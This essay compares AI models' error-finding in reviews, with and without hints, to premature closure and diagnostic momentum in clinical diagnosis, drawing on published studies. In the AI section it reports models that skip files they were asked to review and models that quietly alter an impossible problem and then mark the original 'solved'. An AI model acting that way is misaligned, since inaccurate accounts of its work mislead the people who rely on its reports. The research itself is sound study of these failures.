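# Premature closure in AI assessments and the dependence of error discovery on hints

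## What it takes for a reviewer to find an error

In an AI assessment, a language model reads a scientific paper, a computer program, a patient's case or another model's answer and writes down what is wrong with it. Language models often miss an error when simply asked to review a document, then recognise the same error as soon as someone hints at where it is. Medicine has long studied a related failure in people. Premature closure means settling on a conclusion and no longer looking before the evidence justifies it. Diagnostic momentum means that a diagnosis comes to seem more certain as clinicians pass it on without re-examining it.

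AI reviews are now common enough for the weakness to matter. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes AI peer review as running at production scale in 2026. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) notes that the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society have a partnership to bring assessments from Refine.ink, a commercial AI reviewer, into journal submission. Nobody already knows where the errors are in a paper submitted this way, so the reviewer needs to be capable of unprompted discovery, which means identifying an error from only the work and a neutral request to review it. Prompted recognition, which means identifying an error after receiving a hint about it, is easier to test and to do.

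### The steps between reading and reporting

Suppose that, according to the abstract of a twenty-page drug trial report, 412 patients completed treatment. A table on page 11 lists the completers by hospital as 131, 118, 97 and 46, which add up to 392. Nothing in the text explains the difference.

To catch this error, a reviewer must first choose to check the table's total, out of perhaps two hundred numbers in the paper. It must then compare that total with the sentence in the abstract, ten pages earlier, and not with the number of patients enrolled, which is also different from 392 but should be. Third, it must judge that the two numbers conflict, because they describe the same patients and no footnote accounts for the missing twenty. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) sets out these three steps for conflicts between a paper's figures and its text. In two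 further steps, the reviewer must keep the finding, rather than lose it among forty other notes or explain it away as a typing error, and then report it in the review that people read.

A failure at any step has the same result, a review that doesn't mention the error. Radiology researchers have used eye tracking to distinguish some of these failures. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) describes a study that tracked clinicians' eyes as they searched chest x-rays for lung nodules. In about 30% of the misses, the clinician never looked directly at the nodule. In 25%, they looked at it only briefly. In the remaining 45%, they looked at it for longer or returned to it, but still did not report it.

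When a language model works as an agent and opens files for itself, a log shows which files it opened. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had twelve models review collections of code, mathematical proofs and planning documents. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched and so could not find any errors in it. The measure was generous, since one distinctive line was enough for a file to count as touched, and every collection was small enough for the model to read in full.

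A reviewer can also discuss the right part of a paper without finding the error in it. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,445 reviews of 31 manuscripts, each containing a conflict between figure and text that human peer reviewers had documented. The reviews mentioned the flawed figure 60.6% of the time, but the graders accepted only 3.3% as diagnosing the conflict. The graders were lenient. When two of the researchers rechecked 19 of the accepted reviews, only 10 were confirmed by both. In a narrower comparison, the reviews mentioned flawed figures about as often as sound figures nearby. So a fluent paragraph about a figure is poor evidence that the model compared the figure with anything.

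In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) found failures at the later steps. They gave 14 models mechanics problems, some of which were physically impossible because of one altered value or assumption. In one, the load must lift the end of a beam off its bed, yet a gauge reading has that end moving down. Claude Sonnet 5 picked out the gauge reading, which was the right thing to look at, but misjudged it as confirmation that the end had stayed down. Three more recent models missed 12 of their 90 impossible problems between them. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model stated the flaw and answered a corrected problem, but failed at the last step by still marking the original "solved". *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a similar loss in an AI reviewer that keeps a running log, where some errors appeared in the log but never reached the final review.

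These steps describe the task and needn't correspond to separate stages inside a model. Zhang and colleagues say that their experiments don't measure such stages.

### How much a hint gives away

A hint is anything that narrows, for the reviewer, where the error lies, what kind it is, or whether there is one. In the drug-trial example the possible hints run from nothing to everything:

| Hint | Wording | Work left for the reviewer |
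|---|---|---|
| None | "Review this paper." | All five steps |
| General instruction | "Check this paper for errors." | All five steps, with a clearer purpose |
| Kind of error | "Check that numbers in the abstract agree with the tables." | Pick the right pair of numbers, judge, keep, report |
| Place (a target hint) | "Check the total in the table on page 11." | Connect the total with the abstract, judge, keep, report |
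| Place, plus the statement that it is wrong | "The total on page 11 conflicts with something in the paper." | Work out what it conflicts with, report |
| Full description | "The table has 392 completers and the abstract has 412." | Confirm |

With the target hint, the reviewer can skip most of the search but can still conclude that the total is fine. A reviewer that is also told something is wrong knows that an answer exists and can keep proposing conflicts until one fits. A reviewer given the full description can be right just by agreeing, without checking anything.

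Hints can also be disguised, most commonly as multiple-choice questions. A question that lists four possible errors reveals that an error exists and includes the correct description alongside three wrong ones. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025), for example, turns real inconsistencies that peer reviewers flagged in papers into multiple-choice questions. A good score shows that a model can pick out the right description, but not whether it would have raised the issue unprompted.

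Answer options can help models considerably on exam questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested twelve models on 2,576 medical exam questions, with the options and then without. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least about 24 points. Some of that loss may come from questions that make little sense without their options. But options can also help a model find the answer when it can't see the question. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, took a Ukrainian examination for judges and removed the questions that one model could answer from the options alone. GPT-5.6 then saw only the options for the remaining questions and got 51.5% right, compared with about 25% expected from guessing.

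Students also do better when given answer options, though the evidence is thin. Sher, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education*, pooled six groups of students and at first found no clear difference between choosing an answer and writing one. After they removed one group with a strong opposite result, the rest scored 0.86 standard deviations lower when they had to write the answer.

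### Counting hits and false alarms

To measure how much a hint helps, a tester has to know where the errors are, so testers usually plant errors in a document themselves. The detection rate is the share of planted errors that the reviewer reports. Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in thirty recent preprints, ranging from typos to abstracts that contradict the body of the paper. They then used a one-sentence prompt to ask three leading models for a referee report. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%.

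Human reviewers miss too many errors to serve as a gold standard. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on academic publishing, describes an experiment in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent the papers to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. The reviewers found between 2.6 and 3.0 of the nine errors on average.

A detection rate is easy to inflate, because a reviewer that objects to everything will hit every planted error. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 of them, in the course of making 512 comments. Nobody knows how many of the other comments were justified, since Litvak did not measure false alarms, meaning reports of errors that are not there. (The study does show where planted errors are hardest to find: all seven that escaped every system were deletions, where the reviewer would have had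 to notice that something was missing.)

Measuring false alarms requires a clean control, a matching item without the error. Yang and Wang therefore paired each impossible problem with a solvable twin. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of the 30 impossible problems, but it also rejected 14 of the solvable ones, each time on the ground that the calculation was too hard to do by hand. Its 10 correct rejections are therefore not evidence that it detected the errors.

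Studies don't all define the false-alarm rate the same way. Yang and Wang count the sound problems that a model rejects. Zubeldia and colleagues measure what share of all the complaints a reviewer makes about clean papers is false. For most of their systems that share was below 10%, but if each paper draws many complaints, far more than a tenth of the papers could still receive a false alarm.

The two rates depend on the reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well it tells flawed items from sound ones, and on its reporting threshold, which is how much suspicion it needs before it reports an error. A hint can change either. The hint gain is the detection rate with the hint minus the rate without it on the same items, and it is not enough alone to determine which of the two changed.

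### What the different hints buy

Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same 31 manuscripts under several conditions. With no hint, graders accepted 4.3% of the reviews as diagnosing the conflict. A fairly general request to check for contradictions raised this to 7.0%, an increase small enough to be chance. Naming the figure, without suggesting that it was flawed, raised it to 20.4%. The models therefore mostly lacked something specific to check, rather than an instruction to check. Even with the figure named, about four in five reviews missed the conflict.

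Giving more information doesn't reliably improve detection, either. For 14 of the manuscripts, the researchers also supplied the flawed part of the figure next to the clause it contradicted. The detection rate was 15.5%, compared with 22.6% on the same manuscripts when only the figure was named. Fourteen manuscripts are too few to conclude that the fuller hint did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

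How much a hint about the kind of error helps depends heavily on the error and the model. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted errors in machine-learning papers, including numbers in the abstract that no longer matched a table, as in the drug-trial example. Adding an instruction to compare abstract numbers with tables, and figures with what the text claims about them, raised detection from 12.1% to 22.2%. Both models in that study were older open-weight ones. Zubeldia and colleagues used 978 lines of instructions on what to check and how. On the astrophysics papers, these raised detection from 28.8% to 61.0% for Claude Code, an agent that can run programs. Given the short request, the agent had read each paper and replied, but given the long instructions, it wrote 21 scripts to test the numbers. For GPT-5.5, working without tools, the long instructions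 raised detection by less than one percentage point on the same papers but by 17 points on machine-learning papers.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) provides the clearest case of a hint that helps a reviewer find one kind of error but makes its other judgments worse. The study used short chains of reasoning about moral questions, some with a necessary step deleted. An AI judge asked only to look for factual or logical errors found 31% of the deletions. Adding definitions of three kinds of error, including omission, raised this to 79%, while the false-alarm rate on clean chains stayed at 20%. That looks like a real improvement in telling good chains from bad. A further instruction to look for missing premises in particular raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50% and the judge became worse at spotting contradictions. The paper acknowledges that this last hint is also circular,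 because whoever writes it must already suspect omissions.

### Finding an error and correcting it

A model that can do a task well may still miss the mistakes in someone else's attempt, and a model that can fix a mistake may not have noticed it. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) concludes that skill at solving problems has little bearing on skill at locating the first wrong step in a student's solution. In Yang and Wang's experiment, GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 ordinary problems and rejected 28 of the 30 impossible ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected 7.

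A model can also correct an error without detecting it. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a Claude model detected 10.1% of its own errors and corrected 29.1%. A model that works a problem through again may get it right the second time without identifying what went wrong. When the researchers gave each model its own guess about where the error lay, correction became rarer, falling to 12.8% for Claude. Presumably many of these hints were wrong and directed the model away from the error.

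*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found the same separation in two smaller models. A model's stated confidence helped predict whether it would detect an error. Signals inside the network predicted which errors it could correct, but nothing in its outward behaviour did.

A silent correction can hide an error from the person who needs to know about it. Yang and Wang's models repaired an impossible problem and marked it "solved" in 11 replies. Six of these disclosed the repair in the field for reasons, and five only in the surrounding prose. Software that reads only the status would have passed all 11 along as sound.

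## Premature closure and diagnostic momentum in medicine

A diagnosis in a patient's chart can mislead much as the word "solved" can, because the next doctor may not be able to tell how sure the first one was. Diagnostic errors are common. *Patients are hurt by diagnostic errors more often than you think* (Axios, 2024) reports that researchers examined nearly 2,500 records from 29 academic medical centers, all of patients who had died or moved to intensive care, and found a diagnostic error in about 23% of them. Those patients were unusually ill, and *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) gives typical estimates of 10% to 15% for clinical practice as a whole.

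Researchers have used the term premature closure in two slightly different ways, one of which is reaching a conclusion that the evidence doesn't justify. Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini (1985), in *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning*, gave three case summaries to physicians, medical students and residents (qualified doctors still in specialist training) and asked them for a complete and precise list of each patient's problems. Premature closure was frequent, and occurred at about the same rate at every level of training. Dubeau, Voytovich and Rippey (1986), in *Premature Conclusions in the Diagnosis of Iron-deficiency Anemia*, then examined real records and judged that in 24 of 35 cases the doctors had reached a conclusion that the record didn't seem to justify.

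*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) uses "premature closure" in the other sense, to mean failing to continue considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. A doctor who accepts an unjustified diagnosis usually also stops considering alternatives, but not always. For example, a doctor can write down an unjustified diagnosis and then order the test that would overturn it the next day.

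On either definition, a doctor can close prematurely and still be right. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, Prakash, Bihari and colleagues (2017) reviewed 70 simulated emergencies in which 25 doctors in their first year after medical school treated a computerised mannequin. Two assessors recorded premature closure in 55 of the 70 sessions (78.6%), and the doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 57 of the 70, so at least 42 sessions had both. Premature closure is therefore a fault in how a doctor reaches a diagnosis, and its frequency does not measure how often diagnoses are wrong.

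### One patient's diagnosis over four months

Newman-Toker's article discusses a previously healthy man of 44 who went into hospital after two days of headache and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in two parts of his brain, which suggested cancer or infection. A biopsy showed signs of vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. After consulting specialists in infectious disease, rheumatology and neurology, the hospital team provisionally diagnosed vasculitis of the brain. They gave him steroids and a drug that suppresses the immune system, and sent him home once he improved.

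Over the next month he felt well, but his scans got worse. His doctors slowly reduced the steroids because he felt well, and the next scan was worse again. Four months after his first visit, he came to the emergency department disoriented and struggling to speak and to understand speech. A second biopsy showed glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer.

A later review of the chart found that, during follow-up, the clinicians had gradually come to regard the provisional diagnosis as certain and to record it that way in the notes. As a result, nobody reconsidered the diagnosis, even as the scans contradicted it.

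Newman-Toker doesn't fault the original diagnosis. Vasculitis explained all the recent symptoms, and because it can cause strokes, it made sense to begin treatment before anyone was certain. The premature closure came after treatment, when the team put too much weight on the patient's improvement. Steroids also relieve the symptoms of many brain tumours by reducing the swelling around them. Whether closure is premature therefore depends on the evidence rather than the time elapsed. It can happen months into a case, and a working diagnosis reached within an hour isn't necessarily an example of it.

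The improvement was only weak evidence for vasculitis, as some invented numbers show. Suppose vasculitis and a tumour are the only two candidates, and the biopsy made the probability of vasculitis 80%. If 80% of vasculitis patients and 70% of tumour patients feel better on steroids, the improvement should raise the probability of vasculitis from 80% to 82%.

Passing the diagnosis on can raise a doctor's certainty much further with no new evidence. A second doctor who reads both the biopsy report and a note that says "vasculitis" may count them as separate evidence, though the note is based on the biopsy. Counting the same four-to-one evidence twice gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. A third doctor who counts it three times gets to 98%. This patient's case may have been simpler. In Newman-Toker's account, the pathologist did not adequately convey some uncertainty about the biopsy to the treating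 team, and the team's own uncertainty got lost during treatment and follow-up.

The case also helps to distinguish premature closure and diagnostic momentum from three related terms, whose definitions here follow Newman-Toker and Prakash and colleagues.

| Term | What goes wrong | In this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The doctor fixes on a striking feature early and adjusts too little to later findings | Holding to vasculitis as scan after scan got worse |
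| Confirmation bias | The doctor seeks or credits only what supports the suspected diagnosis | Crediting the improvement on steroids but not the scans |
| Satisfaction of search | The doctor finds one thing and stops looking for others | No clear instance; reporting one mass and missing the other would have been one |
| Premature closure | The doctor settles on a conclusion and ceases to look before the evidence justifies it | No longer asking whether the masses were a tumour |
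| Diagnostic momentum | The diagnosis seems more certain as clinicians pass it on without re-examining it | Provisional vasculitis turning into plain vasculitis |

The team kept ordering scans throughout, but they had stopped using the results to choose between diagnoses. A count of tests ordered would have made them look thorough.

Studies do not always separate premature closure from related biases. Braun, Zwaan and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, counted confirmation bias as part of premature closure. Prakash and colleagues scored premature closure with two questionnaire items, one of which asked whether the doctor tended to anchor on a striking feature. They found that anchoring and premature closure often occurred together, but this overlap in the questionnaire made that result likely.

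### How good the evidence on momentum is

One patient's case can't show how often diagnoses become fixed in this way. The closest thing to direct evidence is the audit of anaemia records by Dubeau and colleagues. They report that most of the conclusions seemed unjustified, but that other physicians accepted them without question and went on to make inappropriate decisions about further diagnosis and treatment. The researchers audited the records with a computer algorithm, which applied the same rules to every case.

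The audit is good evidence that doctors inherit diagnoses without re-examining them, which is half of what diagnostic momentum means. It doesn't show the other half, that doctors become more certain as the diagnosis is passed on, because that would require a record of how sure each doctor was at each handover. The audit is also small, forty years old and confined to one disease.

Malpractice claims provide some indirect evidence. *Missed and delayed diagnoses in the ambulatory setting* examines 181 diagnostic errors from closed claims, and the reviewers judged that handovers had contributed to 36 of them (20%). But handovers can also contribute to errors through lost test results, which have nothing to do with misplaced certainty. The reviewers also knew how the lawsuits had ended, and the study reports that their judgements about error were only moderately reliable.

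Experiments that give clinicians a suggested diagnosis test only one step of diagnostic momentum, the effect of one person's label on the next person's reading of the case. The evidence here for the whole sequence of handovers is one well-documented case and a small audit. It's reasonable to believe that momentum occurs, but these studies don't show how often it does or how much certainty a typical handover adds.

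### One hundred diagnostic errors

There is more evidence that premature closure is common, and its reputation for being common comes mostly from the study by Graber and colleagues. They collected 100 cases of diagnostic error involving internists, doctors who treat adults for internal diseases. The cases came from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospitals' quality assurance work and voluntary reports. Ninety of the errors involved injury, and 33 patients died.

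For each case, the researchers reviewed the records, interviewed the clinicians where they could, and listed every factor that had contributed to the error. They sorted the factors into three groups: "no fault", system-related (such as poor communication or inefficient procedures) and cognitive. Cognitive factors were faulty knowledge, faulty information gathering and faulty synthesis (poor use of the available information), which includes premature closure.

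Seven of the 100 cases involved only no-fault factors. In the other 93, the researchers identified 548 contributing factors, or about six per case. Cognitive factors played a part in 74% of all 100 cases and system-related factors in 65%, so 46 cases must have had both. Faulty synthesis was the most common kind of cognitive problem, while inadequate knowledge was uncommon. Premature closure was the most common single cause.

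Calling premature closure the "most common single cause" can overstate its role. With six factors per case, it usually occurred alongside others, and the study can't show that removing it would have prevented the error. The sample contains only errors that someone noticed and that reached the researchers. The most important limitation is that it contains no correct diagnoses. If doctors stop considering alternatives just as often when they are right, then finding premature closure among errors reveals little about what causes them. This is a serious concern because many of the premature diagnoses in the simulated emergencies were correct.

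### What reviewers see once they know the outcome

A further problem with studying diagnostic errors after the fact is that reviewers already know the outcome when they try to work out why a diagnosis was wrong. This follows from how such errors are defined. In a definition from Graber and colleagues that AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, includes in an overview, a diagnostic error is one "judged from the eventual appreciation of more definitive information". This is a sensible way to decide whether a diagnosis was wrong, but it means that reviewers identify errors only after better information is available.

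Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested how much knowing the outcome of a case affects the biases physicians see in it. They asked 37 physicians to read eight case work-ups and tick the cognitive biases they saw in each on a list. The outcome implied a correct diagnosis in half the cases and a wrong one in the other half. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed correct and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They reported individual biases 73% to 125% more often after an apparent error.

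The physicians who read the same work-up also agreed on which biases it showed only about as often as expected by chance. Their kappa scores for individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

These results show that a reviewer's judgment that a doctor closed prematurely is weak evidence if the reviewer already knows the correct diagnosis. They don't rule out premature closure. They considerably weaken the Graber study's ranking of causes, but not its finding that errors have many causes.

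Raters sometimes agree on such classifications. Voytovich and colleagues reported good agreement about premature closure in particular. Braun and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.86 when a second rater classified a sample of their students' errors. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* (Frey, Braun and colleagues, 2023) reported 0.79 for physicians' errors. In both of the newer studies, the raters had the students' or doctors' written explanations and chose one main cause from a short list, which is easier than identifying any number of biases in a work-up.

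But raters can agree and still be wrong. The raters in both studies classified only wrong diagnoses, so they all knew the outcome and could have shared the same hindsight bias. A better reply to Zwaan and colleagues would be a sign of premature closure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

### Reading time as a sign of closure

In a randomised experiment, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026, *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*) had 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates diagnose 12 short written cases, all based on real patients with confirmed diagnoses. Each case had three versions. A misleading finding appeared near the beginning of one, at the end of another, and nowhere in the third. Each student saw every case once, with four cases in each version.

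The misleading findings were true details that strongly suggested the wrong disease. In one case, a heavy drinker with abdominal pain had an enlarged, irregular liver and other signs of cirrhosis, but he had also had surgery for prostate cancer five years earlier. A student who answered "recurrent prostate cancer" had been misled by his cancer history. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on successive screens, and the computer recorded how long the student spent on each.

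Such a detail could cause errors in two ways, with opposite effects on how long the student takes. If it adds a second plausible diagnosis, the student has to weigh the two, which should take longer. If the student instead accepts the suggested diagnosis and pays less attention to the rest of the case, reading should be faster, mainly when the detail comes early, because a late detail leaves little to skim.

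| Misleading finding | Accuracy (0 to 1) | Errors matching the misleading finding | Seconds per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.490 |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.436 |
| At the end | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.463 |

The misleading detail lowered accuracy wherever it appeared and more than doubled the errors that matched it. Students read about 11% faster when the detail came at the beginning than when it was absent. Their reading time fell most, by about 16%, in the physical examination, which they read after the history. When the detail came at the end, reading time did not differ significantly from the version without it.

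The early detail made students faster and less accurate, which counts against the idea that they were torn between two diagnoses. This result is also the most direct evidence of premature closure in these studies, because no reviewer had to judge what the students were thinking.

The evidence is still not very strong. The average reading time with a late detail lies almost exactly halfway between the other two averages, and the researchers report no test of the early version against the late one. Much of the argument depends on the contrast between early and late, which could therefore be partly chance. Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that students with confirmation bias might also read faster, if they were only checking for support. The researchers also came close to instructing the students to close early, by telling them to imagine a busy emergency room and work as quickly as possible,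 and that "the first impression is often correct".

Qualified doctors showed a similar pattern in the study by Frey and colleagues, though the comparison was not randomised. In the study, 24 physicians who were not hormone specialists worked through simulated patients with hormonal diseases. They spent a median of 199 seconds on test results in the cases they got wrong and 250 seconds in those they got right. One diagnosed migraine in a patient with a hormonal cause of high blood pressure, without opening any laboratory results or scans. The physicians' median confidence was 8 out of 10 whether they were right or wrong, so they had little warning that they should look further.

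Al Essa and colleagues also dispute the view of the emergency physician Pat Croskerry and others that premature closure is a bias. They see it as a consequence of misleading information, which makes a doctor confident enough in an early diagnosis to stop looking.

### Closing early or not knowing

The students' accuracy without any misleading detail was 0.27, on a scale that gave half marks for partly correct answers, so they usually couldn't diagnose these patients even without a distraction. Perhaps they relied on the misleading detail because they had no better idea of the diagnosis.

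Geoffrey Norman, who studies clinical reasoning, and various colleagues have made this a general objection, arguing that gaps in knowledge explain more diagnostic errors than biases do. As Braun and colleagues explain the argument, a doctor can't consider a disease without knowing it well enough to think of it. This looks like premature closure to an observer, but the doctor has run out of diagnoses to consider. *Dual process models of clinical reasoning* (Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, 2024) restates the case for the central role of knowledge.

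The study by Braun and colleagues supports this objection. They had 88 medical students in Munich diagnose eight simulated patients with breathlessness, tracked which results each student opened, and asked for a written explanation of each diagnosis. The students misdiagnosed 304 of the 704 cases. Inadequate diagnostic skills, such as misreading an x-ray, accounted for 24% of the errors and inadequate knowledge for 16%, compared with 10% for premature closure.

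The students' explanations show why a chart alone can't reveal the cause of a diagnostic error. One student who missed tuberculosis had seen the bacteria in the laboratory report but couldn't remember what they indicated. Another diagnosed a blood clot in the lung, citing the patient's age, risk factors and sudden symptoms, but the patient was actually hyperventilating. Braun and colleagues classified the first error as missing knowledge and the second as premature closure.

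A student may leave a test result unopened because they don't know that the diagnosis requires it, don't see why it matters for this patient, or have stopped considering the disease it would reveal. These reasons look the same in a hospital record. Braun and colleagues suggest that the Graber study may therefore have misclassified gaps in knowledge as premature closure.

Al Essa and colleagues, four of whom have also written with Norman, report that in their earlier experiments, misleading information had no effect on physicians who knew enough about the diseases involved, particularly the findings that distinguish them from similar diseases. In the malpractice study, too, reviewers listed lack of knowledge as a factor in 48% of errors, far more than "uncommon" would suggest.

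Royce, Hayes and Schwartzstein (2019), in *Teaching Critical Thinking*, dispute Norman's conclusion and argue for teaching medical students about cognitive biases. They note that clinicians usually reason quickly, rarely write down the steps and may not be aware of them. If so, studies that rely on what clinicians write will tend to miss biases, just as studies that rely on charts will tend to miss gaps in their knowledge. Croskerry, Campbell and Petrie (2023), in *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis*, suggest that seeing medicine as both an art and a science may have put clinicians off cognitive science.

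Comparing people at different stages of training gives a stronger reply. If premature closure were only a result of ignorance, it should become rarer as doctors learn more, but Voytovich and colleagues found it equally often at every level. Braun and colleagues say that it increases with expertise, but the evidence is mostly about its share of doctors' errors. That share can grow even if premature closure becomes no more frequent, because doctors make fewer mistakes from ignorance as they learn.

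In the two simulation studies, premature closure accounted for errors in 29 of the students' 704 cases (4%) and 9 of the physicians' 111 cases (8%). The physicians' rate was therefore no lower, even when measured against all cases. However, Frey and colleagues had picked the cases that gave the most trouble in a pilot, and nine errors is a very small number. This rough comparison doesn't suggest that knowledge eliminates premature closure, but it can't show that experience makes it worse.

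The objection succeeds against the claim that premature closure is the leading cause of diagnostic error, because that claim depends on reviewers who knew the outcome and often couldn't see what the doctor knew. The objection is weaker against the claim that people sometimes stop looking even though they know enough to do better.

A hint can help to tell these cases apart. The question "What else could this be?" would not help a doctor who had never heard of glioblastoma, but a doctor who had merely stopped considering it might answer at once. Prakash and colleagues came close to running this test. At the end of each simulated emergency, a senior colleague arrived and asked the young doctor to explain the diagnosis. If it was wrong, the colleague asked what else it could be, and what evidence there was for and against each possibility. The researchers concluded from these interviews that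 all the doctors knew how the conditions present, although many did not fully know how to treat them.

That suggests the doctors who missed the diagnosis weren't simply ignorant of it. But only about ten sessions ended without the correct diagnosis, and the doctors had already had some help before the senior colleague came in. The patient and the nurse had been asking them what was wrong and why they thought so, and had sometimes hinted at a different diagnosis. Some doctors still kept to their first idea, which the assessors counted as a sign of confirmation bias.

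## How a suggested diagnosis changes what clinicians notice

The young doctors in those emergencies heard hints from the patient, the nurse and a senior colleague, so nobody can tell how much any one hint helped. In a cleaner experiment, every clinician sees the same patients and the researchers change only what the clinician hears about them. Brooks, LeBlanc and Norman (2000) did this with photographs in *On the Difficulty of Noticing Obvious Features in Patient Appearance*. Geoffrey Norman also argues that gaps in knowledge explain more diagnostic errors than biases do, but these results limit that argument because even experts overlooked signs that textbooks use as examples.

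### Signs in plain view

Medical students and experts looked at head-and-shoulder photographs of patients, each showing a key sign of the patient's disease. Three quarters of the photographs came from textbooks, where they presumably appeared because the sign was easy to see, but both groups still had trouble noticing the signs. When the researchers described the signs in words, both groups' diagnostic accuracy rose by about 20%. When the researchers instead suggested the correct diagnosis, both groups reported seeing more of the signs.

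Other physicians had rated the key signs as unambiguous before the study, but Hannah and Brooks (2006) note in *Producing Biased Diagnoses With Unambiguous Stimuli* that those physicians may have known or guessed the diagnosis. If so, the signs may have seemed clearer to them than to someone with no diagnosis in mind, much as biases seem clearer to a reviewer who knows the diagnosis was wrong.

A clinician who hears a description of the sign no longer has to find it or recognize it as abnormal, only to work out which disease it fits. Some of the 20% gain may therefore have come from clinicians who had seen a patient's puffy eyes and thought nothing of them. A clinician who hears the diagnosis still has to find the sign, so the half of the experiment that suggested a diagnosis is better evidence about what clinicians notice.

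*The Effects of Manipulating the Degree of Belief in a Diagnostic Hypothesis*, a master's thesis by LeBlanc (1996), describes a similar, earlier unpublished study by Norman, Brooks and others. Students and experienced internists went through 15 cases three times, first with a short case history, then with a photograph added, and finally with a description of the signs in the photograph as well. Their accuracy rose by about the same amount each time. In the third round, half of the experts were told the diagnosis instead of getting the description, and listed the signs they could see. They named 102 of the 162 signs, leaving out more than a third, while the experts who didn't know the diagnosis named 83.

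### Seeing more or reporting more

A doctor looking at a patient's photograph who has just heard "Cushing's disease", a hormonal disorder that can make the face rounder, might look again and see a round face they had overlooked. They might also list the signs they remember of Cushing's, whether or not the photograph shows them. Both would produce a longer list of signs, but only the first involves greater sensitivity, while the second reflects a lower threshold for reporting. Brooks and colleagues concluded that their participants had become more sensitive to the signs in the photographs, and that a greater readiness to report did not explain the gain.

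To tell whether a suggested diagnosis only lowers the threshold for reporting signs, researchers need to know how often people report signs that the disease can cause but that this patient doesn't show. LeBlanc explains that if the threshold is all that changes, people should report more of the disease's signs whether they are visible or not. If people can still tell which signs are present, the increase should be confined to those signs.

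The standard measure of sensitivity, d′, is the z-score of the hit rate minus the z-score of the false-alarm rate, where a z-score is a distance from the middle of a bell curve. In the unpublished study, the experts' hit rate was 51% without the diagnosis and 63% with it. LeBlanc notes that the experts who knew the diagnosis also seemed more likely to list signs that fitted the disease but weren't in the pictures, though this comes from a qualitative reading and no rate is given.

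Suppose the experts without the diagnosis reported 10% of the absent signs. Their d′ would be 0.03 − (−1.28), or 1.31. The experts with the diagnosis would have the same d′ if they reported 16% of the absent signs. Six extra false alarms per hundred absent signs could therefore account for the whole improvement, even if no one had seen anything new.

LeBlanc's own experiment covered absent signs as well as visible ones. Fifty-eight medical students looked at 16 photographs. Some heard one suggested diagnosis for each patient, some heard five, and some came up with their own. A fourth group got no case history and was told not to make a diagnosis. All the students first listed the important signs they could see. They then turned the page and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely the patient was to have each of six signs LeBlanc named.

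Students with a diagnosis in mind listed more of its signs than students without one. Their ratings of the named signs, however, hardly differed:

| Sign that LeBlanc named | Mean rating, one diagnosis suggested | Mean rating, no diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the disease and is visible | 4.37 | 4.24 |
| Fits the disease but isn't visible | 3.08 | 2.95 |
| Neither fits nor is visible | 2.33 | 2.47 |

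Once LeBlanc had named a sign, the students judged it about equally well with or without the diagnosis, but the diagnosis mattered when they had to think of the signs themselves. This closely matches the difference between prompted recognition and unprompted discovery, in the same students and on the same photographs. The comparison is flawed because the students without a diagnosis also lacked the case history, which may have helped the others list signs.

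Practising clinicians behave similarly. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman (2004), in *Using Comprehensive Feature Lists to Bias Medical Diagnosis*, observe that clinicians routinely report fewer signs in a case than they later agree are present. This later agreement could be mere compliance, since it's easy to agree with a list someone else has made. LeBlanc's students, at least, gave low ratings to the unrelated signs, so they didn't accept every sign she showed them.

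### Wrong suggestions

A suggested diagnosis can also be wrong. LeBlanc, Norman and Brooks (2001), in *Effect of a Diagnostic Suggestion on Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked medical students and residents to judge how plausible a diagnosis was before giving their own. This suggestion was sometimes correct and sometimes a plausible alternative. According to Hannah and Brooks, it shifted the probability that participants accepted the suggested diagnosis by 20% to 70%. Participants also became more likely to report signs that fitted it. The diseases were fairly well known, such as lupus and stomach cancer, and the photographs again came from textbooks.

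Just considering the suggested diagnosis changed both the participants' own diagnosis and the evidence they reported for it, even though nobody had told them the suggestion was right.

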